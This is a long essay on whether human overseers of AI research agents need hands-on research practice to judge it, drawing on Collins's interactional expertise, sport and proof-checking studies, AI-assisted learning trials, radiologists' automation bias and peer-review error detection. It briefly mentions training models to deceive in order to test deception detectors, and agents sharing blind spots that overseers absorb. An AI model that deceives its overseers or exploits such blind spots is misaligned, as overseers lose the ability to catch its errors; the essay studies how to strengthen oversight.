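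A careful person with the records could find the time-zone mistake without having built a detector. Testing with artificial pulses takes more understanding, because someone has to judge whether the pulses are similar enough to real waves for the test to be valid. Alignment researchers face the same problem. If a test finds no deception in a model, the model may have none or the test may have missed it. Researchers can train a model to deceive and see whether the test catches it, but they then have to judge whether the planted deception resembles deception that might arise by itself.

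The regress explains why written criteria aren't enough to judge a new result, but it doesn't establish whether the people who judge it have to be practising researchers.

### Expertise from conversation

Collins's laboratory studies are among the best evidence for tacit knowledge, but Collins also developed the main challenge to the idea that people can get it only by doing the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. They argue that spoken language carries a lot of tacit knowledge, so someone who talks with specialists for long enough can understand a practice well enough to make technical judgements as good as theirs, though still not run the experiment. People can't learn to judge this way from textbooks or lectures,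 because the knowledge is in the talk of working researchers.

The most persuasive argument for this comes from the division of labour. As Collins points out, nobody practises "gravitational-wave physics" as a whole. One person designs mirror suspensions and another analyses data, and neither can do the other's job. They can coordinate only because each understands the other's work, and that understanding comes mostly from talking. An outsider who learns the same language lacks only the one or two specialities that each insider has.

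Collins was such an outsider. From the mid-1990s, he spent about ten years travelling to physicists' conferences and talking physics with them over meals. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

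The test had important limits, which Collins and Evans acknowledge. The rules banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test covered only one exceptional person's ability to explain physics in words. Seven judges may have been undecided because Collins knew a great deal, or because seven questions were too few to tell.

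Larger studies support the general idea. Blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted, while most sighted people rarely talk with the blind. Collins reports that when each group pretended in writing to be the other, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

### Referees and managers

Collins and Evans claim that peer review and the assessment of grants would be impossible without interactional expertise. Reviewers have rarely used every technique in the papers they judge. Committees that make technical decisions don't run calculations or experiments either, as Collins saw at the US National Science Foundation. They talk about what other people's calculations and experiments found. (This is a claim about where reviewers get their understanding, and doesn't tell us how accurate they are.)

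Technical managers are the closest parallel to overseers. Francis Halzen directed IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. He was a theorist with no special skill in building such equipment, and had never been to the South Pole when Collins and Evans wrote about the project. He told Collins that he visited the laboratory building the components to talk to the engineers, not to be near the apparatus.

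*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, argues that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The physicist would know some basic physics and have experience with mathematics, instruments and data. The reviewer also objected to the ban on mathematics, after an experimenter in the field confirmed that mathematics was central to the work.

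Collins and Evans call this kind of carried-over skill referred expertise. They say it is unclear whether managers rely on it or on interactional expertise, and that the answer "does not seem to matter very much". The distinction matters a lot for AI oversight. Halzen had done physics research, as had the managers of LIGO, the large American gravitational-wave detector. Their careers show that people can direct research without having done that particular kind, but not that someone who has never done any research could do it.

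### Ribeiro and Lima's objection

Rodrigo Ribeiro took a doctorate under Collins and Evans and later spent a year working with Dreyfus. His *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* linked different types of experience to different types of tacit knowledge, using accounts from novices training to run a huge nickel plant in Brazil. In *The value of practice* (2016), Ribeiro and Lima used this scheme to argue against interactional expertise. They distinguished learning from talk alone, learning from talk while close enough to see the work, and learning by doing the work. They argued that what people can understand depends on which of these they have had.

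Ribeiro and Lima wrote that there was "not a single example" of someone gaining this expertise from talk alone. Collins had visited the detectors and watched physicists at work. Ribeiro and Lima also questioned what the pretending games measure. A judge who can't think of a revealing question will be fooled by a poor pretender, so the results may depend more on the judges than on what the pretenders know.

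In their reply, Collins and Evans accept that the judges matter, but point out that pretenders still have to give plausible answers. They also accept that seeing a practice helps people learn about it faster, but deny that seeing it is necessary. Trainees at the nickel plant said site visits were useful, but more conversation might have taught them the same things. On his own visits to detectors, Collins mostly saw concrete tunnels and steel tubes, which explain very little about gravitational waves.

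Collins and Evans's best counterexample is a blind participant who had lost their sight in early childhood. A sighted judge asked how accurately people can see where a tennis ball lands. The participant answered that players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually in line with the court's markings, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. The participant could hardly have learned this by watching tennis. Collins and Evans admit that the experiment is imperfect, since participants had been able to see for a few years.

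The two sides disagree mainly about what is possible in principle. They are closer on what works well in practice, which is what a laboratory needs to know. Collins and Evans write that a sociologist would be a fool to refuse a chance to work alongside the people being studied. Collins needed about a decade of intense contact to pass the test without doing any physics. A new overseer who ran some experiments would very likely learn faster, so there is a good case for including hands-on work in training, whether or not overseers should continue it afterwards.

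A later experiment, *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), tested how well judges could tell blind people's descriptions of how they cross a street from descriptions by sighted people pretending to be blind. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 other sighted people. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94, the specialists 0.68 and the other sighted judges 0.44. For a judge who favours neither answer, these scores correspond to about 68%, 63% and 59% correct.

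The specialists had 13 years of experience on average, yet their lead over other sighted people was small enough to be due to chance. Working closely with practitioners may therefore not be enough to make someone judge as they do. The evidence is not strong, because the genuine descriptions were much longer than the fake ones, and spotting a pretender is different from finding an error.

### From good conversation to catching a flaw

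Passing a conversation test shows that someone can give the answers an expert would give. An overseer has to notice when an expert's answer, or an agent's, is wrong. In 2015 Collins took a new test that comes closer to this, because people marked answers as well as giving them. A physicist set eight questions, and each answer could earn up to four marks, for a maximum of 32. Collins reports these average totals:

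| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by physicists from other fields | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |

Collins separated the specialists from the astronomers by ten marks, about as well as the specialists did. The two physicists from other fields separated them by only four, and one of the two marked almost at random. This counts against the *Physics World* reviewer's view that general experience of physics is worth more than fluency in the field. But the groups were tiny, and the questions required explanations rather than calculations, which gave the other physicists little chance to use their mathematics.

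The specialists also already agreed on most of the answers, so marking them showed whether Collins knew what the field believed. But nobody in the field may have noticed a flaw in a new result. Three episodes from Collins's fieldwork give some idea of how well an interactional expert does in that situation.

In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, LIGO's director, about whether LIGO could be built with confidence. Barish pointed out that a prototype with 40-metre arms already measured movements as finely as LIGO needed to, and that LIGO's arms would be 100 times longer, which would provide the rest of the required sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of strengthening the laser light that LIGO would rely on. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, though not of a fundamental kind. A good overseer should ask questions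 like this, but Collins was drawing on the doubts of a LIGO scientist who had worked on the prototype, and LIGO did later reach its planned sensitivity. Collins and Evans quote Collins's verdict that interactional expertise is almost never enough for judgements like Barish's.

On another occasion Collins corrected a professional. LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, believed that stray light was causing noise in a Japanese detector. Collins had learned on a visit there that shaking the tube that carried the light did not affect the output, and by telling Sanders this he persuaded him that stray light was not the cause. Collins and Evans rightly count this as a success for interactional expertise, but the Japanese physicists did the experiment and interpreted it, while Collins knew that the result mattered and whom to tell.

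Collins did less well without a physicist's argument to build on. Trying to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis independently led Collins into another heated disagreement with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

These episodes suggest that a fluent outsider can recognise a good objection and pass it on, but may depend on practitioners to find it first. That ability would still be very useful to an overseer who can consult human researchers, but much less useful to one working alone with a set of agents.

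It is also hard to know when an overseer is fluent enough. A review in American Scientist criticized *Rethinking Expertise* for not specifying how much interactional expertise is adequate. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) proposed extending the term to people who can interact productively with experts even if they could not pass as experts. Collins and Evans resisted this because people easily believe they understand a science when they don't, and they note that a clear explanation can create that false impression. This is a concern for overseers who get most of their knowledge from well-written AI summaries.

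### How expertise goes out of date

The 2015 test also showed how judgement can decline. One question asked why engineers might put a future detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape changes in the air's gravitational pull as wind and weather altered its density, and marked the physicists down for answering differently. Collins's answer had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the change, and so "thought the physicists were all wrong and I was right".

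Collins estimated that lost knowledge had shifted the marks given to the physicists by about two out of 32, and thought a short conversation could repair most such gaps. Knowing whom to believe was harder to recover. In 1996 Weber published a paper that linked his earlier gravitational-wave claims to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like respectable, even sensational, physics. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber no longer had any credibility. By 2015 Collins could no longer make many judgements about whom to believe. He saved emails from the first two days of discussion of a possible detection, and roughly knew 20 of the 45 people who wrote them. He guessed that a few years earlier he would have known about 40.

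This is good evidence that expertise fades when someone loses touch with a field, but not that it fades when someone stops doing research, because Collins had never done any physics. Past achievement also doesn't guarantee that someone's judgement stays sound. Collins and Evans cite Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, prominent scientists whose views contributed to the South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. Collins and Evans blame out-of-date expertise, though plenty of scientists with equally old experience did not make this mistake.

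Staying in touch takes a lot of time, however. When his expertise was strong, Collins often took more than half a dozen flights a year to see physicists, and it declined when this fell to about one meeting a year. An overseer who gives up research to save time gains nothing if staying current takes just as much time in conversation. A few days of experiments each quarter could take less time, although nobody has compared the two.

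A person may be able to understand a field without practising it, but only if other people do practise it. In Collins's tennis example, someone who has never played can learn to understand the game by talking to players, but if nobody played, there would be no talk to learn from. Collins and Evans suggest that the language of a practice would wither or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say the idea still needs testing. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) still holds that fluency in the language is enough for sound judgement. If both claims are right, only some people in a field need to keep producing research. People have raised similar fears that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could be lost if the whole community of weapons makers stopped working.

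### If the remaining practitioners are AI systems

None of these studies covered a field in which machines run the experiments. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". AI agents now run experiments and discuss them fluently, so overseers could have long technical conversations with them. If people pick up tacit knowledge through conversation, perhaps overseers could learn enough this way, and no human would have to keep producing research.

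Agents have some advantages as informants. They are always available, and they can keep a record of every command and failed run, which the laser builders didn't do. An overseer could search that record for a detail like the short wires, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. An agent that didn't notice the detail's importance would have no reason to mention it.

Learning whom to trust would also be different with AI agents. Collins had to get to know dozens of physicists, each with their own habits and biases. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an overseer would have fewer of these to learn. But that knowledge may go out of date as soon as the laboratory switches models.

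More seriously, overseers could learn the agents' mistakes along with their skills. If agents routinely treat a weak test as good evidence, a person who learned the subject from them will probably think the test is good too. Collins depended on physicists in the same way for his understanding of physics, but they worked in rival groups that had good reason to attack one another's results, as they did with Weber's. Agents that share the same blind spots would be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

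Laboratories could test whether talking to agents is enough by adapting Collins's marking exercise. They could have three groups judge the same new results, some with planted flaws: overseers who learn about experiments only from agents, overseers who also talk to human researchers, and overseers who still do research.

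## Experiments: do people who do the work judge it better?

Psychologists have run simpler comparisons in other fields, asking people who can do a task and people who only watch or study it to judge the same performances. Sport suits these comparisons best because some people spend their careers watching a game they don't play, and because it is clear whether a ball went in.

### Basketball players, coaches and journalists

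For *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of basketball free shots to ten elite players, ten novices and ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists). Half of the shots went in. The researchers stopped each video at one of ten points, from 0.43 to 1.62 seconds in, and participants answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds, so participants had to judge clips that ended before then from the shooter's body alone.

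| Group | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

(The last two columns follow from the first two.)

The players were clearly better than both other groups. The coaches and journalists were hardly more accurate than the novices, but they were more willing to commit to an answer, so they made more mistakes. With ten people in each group, that difference in mistakes could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it should worry anyone who plans to learn a field by watching it, because the coaches and journalists had gained confidence without gaining much accuracy.

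In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement, and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. Watching basketball shots strengthened the response in both players and expert watchers, but only the players' responses changed at a particular moment in shots that were going to miss. The researchers suggest that players' brains partly simulate the movement they see, in enough detail to detect what is wrong with it.

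Later experiments cast some doubt on the players' advantage. *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* (Li and Feng, 2020) tested 88 men and found that college and recreational players beat non-athletes only when the clip showed the ball falling towards the basket. The early advantage did not reappear, perhaps because these players were not professionals. According to *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, several studies have found that players do better only on shots that go in, and one found that players were worse than novices at predicting their own misses. Someone who tends to answer "in" will score well on successful shots and badly on the rest, even if they see no more than anyone else. Such a bias can't explain much of the 2008 result, though, because the players in that experiment made very few wrong predictions of either kind.

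### Gymnastics judges

Gymnastics judges work more like overseers, since they grade the quality of a performance. In one video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on a balance beam skill. Judges who could do the skill on the beam themselves were better at rating it than judges who could not.

The advantage did not show up in a later test. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner (2018), in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, had 35 judges rate 21 gymnasts on the vault and tracked where the judges looked. Being able to do the skill made no difference to the quality of their judgements, but judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one. Judges who could do the skill looked at much the same parts of the gymnast's body as the highly licensed judges, with extra attention to the feet. Their own experience may have affected where they looked without improving their judgements. But with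 only 35 judges split into two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Even if physical practice improves physical judgement, there are good reasons to doubt that the same applies to research. The basketball players had a fraction of a second to read another person's body, and the proposed explanation depends on the brain's control of movement. An overseer can spend a day on a report and ask for another experiment, and noticing a bad control group does not obviously depend on movement control. Some subjects also seem easier than others to learn through words. Collins, who had never done any physics, did far better in tests against physicists than the coaches and journalists did against players.

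### Students and mathematicians judging proofs

Mathematical proof is a better comparison, because the judge works from a written argument and has no time limit. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four short arguments by earlier students. Each was meant to prove that if the square of a positive whole number n is divisible by 3, then so is n, but only one of the arguments did. Before reading them, the eight undergraduates tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded.

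On first reading, the students got 15 of their 32 verdicts right. By the end of an interview of about an hour, they had 26 right. The interviewer, who also taught their course, answered questions and prompted them to keep thinking, but never told them which arguments were valid. The students could also no longer answer "unsure" in the final round. Their judgement improved without their working on any more proofs of their own.

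One of the flawed arguments proved only the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. This doesn't prove the theorem, just as the fact that all dogs are animals doesn't prove that all animals are dogs. Only the two students who had proved the theorem spotted this. But seven of the eight eventually rejected the argument, so most of the others judged it correctly without fully identifying what was wrong. The eighth accepted it and wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

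Proving the theorem also misled one of the two. She had made a false start herself, and then wrongly saw the same mistake in another student's argument. Two people are too few to settle whether proving the theorem improved their judgement or they were just better at mathematics.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments, plus two others, to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. The students accepted them 28 times out of 54, about as often as they would have by guessing.

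The mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the other three arguments. Five of them rejected the one that Selden and Selden regard as a valid proof. Five accepted an argument that rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n. Selden and Selden consider this gap so large that filling it would amount to proving the theorem. Only four of the 18 students accepted that argument, but the difference between the groups could be chance.

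The missing step is true because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Mathematicians know this, so some of them may have supplied the reason themselves. Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether the mathematicians overlooked problems or just had different standards for how much an argument may leave out. The mathematicians reliably caught plain errors but agreed much less about gaps. An overseer who reads an agent's report may often face gaps, because an agent can leave out a step that an expert will fill in from habit.

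The two groups took about the same time, but students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why each line followed from the one before. This supports the earlier point that quick checking can still take a great deal of skill.

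We can't tell from this experiment whether the mathematicians owed this skill to doing research, because they also had many more years of education than the students and their job includes teaching mathematics. Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025) got a little closer to the link between producing and judging by studying only students. In *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, they tested 153 undergraduates on all three activities. Two skills, one for constructing proofs and one for understanding and checking them, best explained the results. The skills were closely related but separate, so a student's ability to produce proofs is a good but imperfect guide to how well they judge them.

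A close relation between producing work and judging it doesn't show which skill leads to the other. Greefrath (2023) suggests that students may have trouble constructing proofs partly because they check their own attempts badly. If so, judging well helps people produce better work, and a laboratory that saw good researchers judging well could easily conclude, wrongly, that its overseers should practise producing research.

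### Learning to program with and without AI

All of these comparisons are between people who already differed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, assigned people to groups at random, which should roughly balance out differences in talent. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full, correct solution, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

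The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, read it, and understand the ideas behind the library, but not whether they could write code. This makes the trial relevant to oversight, because the tested skills are roughly those people would need to judge code written by an AI.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67%. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) If AI made no difference to learning, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but the difference was not statistically significant.

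The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin point out that both groups saw plenty of working code, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it fits the idea that people learn to recognise mistakes partly by making them, and it is the best experimental support so far for having future overseers do some work by hand.

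Not everyone who used AI learned little. After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

- Four people had the assistant write everything. They were the fastest, and averaged 39% on the quiz.
- Four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code. They were the slowest, and averaged 24%.
- Seven asked only about concepts and resolved their errors themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI.
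- Two had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86%.

Of another seven participants, the three who asked for explanations along with the code did much better than the four who drifted into full delegation. The two who averaged 86% behaved much as a conscientious overseer would, but two people are far too few to rely on. Participants also chose their own habits, so the more curious or able programmers may simply have asked better questions. If a larger trial confirmed the pair's result, a laboratory could get much of the benefit of hands-on work by having overseers question agents closely about what they had done.

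Shen and Tamkin also ran a pilot with 20 people, which is the closest thing to a replication in these data. They found an even larger gap in quiz scores, although the AI group was also clearly faster in the pilot. In two earlier pilots on a different recruitment platform, they couldn't stop people in the no-AI group from using AI. About 35% used it in the first and 25% in the second, after explicit warnings. A laboratory that introduced a practice regime might have the same difficulty.

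*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautiously concludes from the trials so far that how people divide the thinking with AI matters, not whether they use it. It leaves open whether AI is eroding learning at scale, since trials are small and records of everyday use don't measure what people learn.

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's agents. People had to type their questions, and some spent several minutes composing one. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people who don't have to work out what to ask will think less about the task.

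Most importantly, the trial tests how people form a skill, not how experts keep one, so it doesn't show that a researcher with ten years' experience will lose their judgement after a year of directing agents. But the participants weren't beginners at programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. At every level of experience, people who worked without AI scored higher on average. The participants still had to learn Trio, and an experienced overseer will be in the same position whenever agents start to use an unfamiliar method.

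### Learning from worked examples

A well-known finding from educational psychology counts against making beginners do everything themselves. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples (problems shown with full solutions) than from spending the same time trying to solve problems. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution leaves them little attention for understanding why it works.

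The advantage of studying worked solutions over solving problems shrinks as people learn, and can reverse. Once someone knows the steps, reading them again wastes effort, and solving a new problem teaches more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Inglis and Alcock suggest it might apply to proofs, because detail that helps weaker students could distract stronger ones.

A new overseer may therefore learn less from starting with a month of failed experiments than from studying good ones with someone who can explain the choices behind them. Hands-on work could come later. The finding gives less support for excusing experienced overseers from practice, because examples work least well for experienced people.

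Worked examples have also been checked for correctness, unlike the material overseers have to judge, so a person who learns by reading agents' reports can't assume the reports are correct. Selden and Selden recommend that students practise on real flawed arguments by other students, because textbook proof-checking exercises usually contain a single planted error and look nothing like the muddled arguments people actually produce. A laboratory could make similar exercises from agents' experiments in which it has since found faults.

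### Radiologists given wrong advice

People who have a skill don't always use it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and place each in a standard category (Health Imaging, *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*). Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong.

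Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. They were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced group to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still erred in more than half of these cases. This is discouraging for anyone relying on skilled people to catch an AI system's errors.

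This is good evidence that experience helps, but a practice regime would provide a slightly different kind of experience. A radiologist who reads a mammogram judges an image but doesn't have to make one. The experienced readers had spent years reaching their own verdicts, most of them presumably without seeing a machine's answer. The closest equivalent for an overseer would be to review research without seeing an AI system's assessment of it, which takes fewer resources than running experiments.

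In another mammography experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have missed some cancers because they stopped searching, and it is hard to see how doing more research by hand would prevent an overseer from doing the same.

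The Radiological Society of North America's report on the study lists some direct remedies that Dratsch suggested. The system could display a confidence level for each answer, users could learn how it reaches them, and employers could make sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. A laboratory could also have overseers write down their verdicts before they see the agent's conclusion. These measures would take much less of an overseer's time than a practice regime, though the mammography experiments didn't test them.

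### Past experience, current practice and talent

Professional basketball players and active research mathematicians have practised for years, still do the work, and probably had unusual talent from the start. When they judge better than others, any of these could be the reason. If the reason is talent, a laboratory should choose its overseers for talent and need not make them practise.

The gymnastics tests come closer to isolating the ability to do the task, because everyone in them was a judge. But judges who can still do a skill on the beam may be younger or may have been better gymnasts than the others, and some who can't do it now may once have been able to. None of these experiments has a separate group of people who used to do the work well and then stopped, though many overseers are about to be in that position. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies followed people who already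 had the skill, but it did not randomly assign them to use AI.

To test whether still doing research by hand affects how well people judge it, someone would have to tell a random half of a group of experienced researchers to stop, then compare how well the two halves judged new work a year or more later. With about 30 people in each half, this experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial. An effect half that size would require about 115 in each half for the same chance of detection, which could be more alignment overseers than any single laboratory has.

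## Track records: how well do active researchers judge new research?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best substitute is the record of people who already judge research. For decades, journals and funding agencies have relied on active researchers to judge new work. If doing research makes people good judges of it, these researchers should judge new work well, and those who do more research should judge it better.

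### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Godlee and colleagues were testing whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports, but neither change helped.

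*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with a similar result. The researchers sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can make the trial's result worthless, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed it.

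Training some of the reviewers, either face to face or with a self-taught package, made only a slight difference. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012) describes the gain from one self-taught package as marginal and gone after six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though the trials varied a lot. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from a later set of ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. This is weak evidence about practice regimes, because a short course on reviewing is very different from running experiments.

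Missing about 70% of major errors would be a bad record for someone who approves alignment research. Overseers have some advantages over journal reviewers, though. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, while an overseer can take a day and ask for another run. Journals also use several reviewers, and if three people each had an independent 30% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to catch tends to be hard for the others.

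Assuming most of these reviewers did research themselves, the trials show that doing research is not enough to make someone catch most errors. The trials did not compare them with reviewers who had given up research, and those reviewers might do even worse.

### Who reviews best

Other studies have looked for what good reviewers have in common. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for a leading journal of emergency medicine and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank, formal training in appraising research, nor experience leading a grant-funded project predicted better reviews. Younger reviewers and those at university-run hospitals did slightly better. Overall, reviewers' backgrounds were nearly useless for prediction, since a statistical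 model based on them would have ranked an acceptable review above an unacceptable one only about 52% of the time.

The most direct evidence on whether active researchers are better reviewers is an earlier analysis of BMJ reviewers that Callaham and Tercier summarise. It found no association between review quality and whether the reviewer was a research investigator at the time. Younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics tended to write better reviews, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation.

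This counts against the claim that judges must keep producing research, but there are three reasons to treat it with caution. First, editors rated the quality of the reviews, but nobody checked how many errors the reviewers had missed. Second, the emergency medicine journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, so fewer than 7% of the reviews in that study were unsatisfactory, which left little variation in quality to explain. Third, an investigator may do little hands-on research, spending the week writing grant applications while students run the experiments. The small advantage of younger reviewers would fit the idea that hands-on work helps, since younger researchers usually do more of it, but Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have more time.

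### Forecasting results

Forecasts can be checked against results, while ratings of reviewers depend on editors' opinions. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how hard people would work at a task under 15 different conditions, which varied the pay or used ideas from behavioural economics. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more experience with this kind of setting were no more accurate than other experts.

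Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the results, but no better at ranking the 15 conditions. Someone choosing which of several experiments to run mostly needs the ranking. Forecasters' effort, confidence and demonstrated ability predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. A laboratory could therefore choose its overseers partly by testing them on experiments whose results it already knows, and average several people's forecasts instead of relying on its most senior researcher.

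### Grant reviewers who work close to the topic

Working in the same area does seem to help experts choose which projects to fund. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of active scientists score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about applications in their own area.

Reviewers' expertise is hard to separate from their bias, because the best applicants may also be the ones most reviewers know. In a 2013 draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Li then compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but different numbers of permanent members, who have more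 influence. Each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Committees with close members were also better at identifying applications that led to influential work.

The extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects, measured by later citations, by around 3%. Everyone on these committees was an active scientist, so the benefit came from knowing the topic, which people may be able to keep up through reading and conversation. The bias is also a risk for overseers who stay in practice by running one kind of experiment, because they may come to favour proposals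 for more of them.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

All these reviewers judged written work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well judgements of an idea hold up once someone carries it out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each idea was a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as safety, bias or factual accuracy. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas as written proposals.

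The 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method itself, and at the end they wrote a four-page paper. A group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing whose ideas they were. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
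|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower once the projects were carried out. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the human ideas' did. Reviewers had rated the AI proposals more highly than the results justified.

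The first reviewers were also poor at telling good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and its overall score as a paper was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting as proposals even tended to be less exciting as papers, with a correlation of −0.32. With about 20 ideas in each group, the true correlations could be moderately positive, and disagreement among reviewers would also push the measured correlations towards zero. Still, these results give no sign that research experience let people reliably predict which ideas would lead to good papers.

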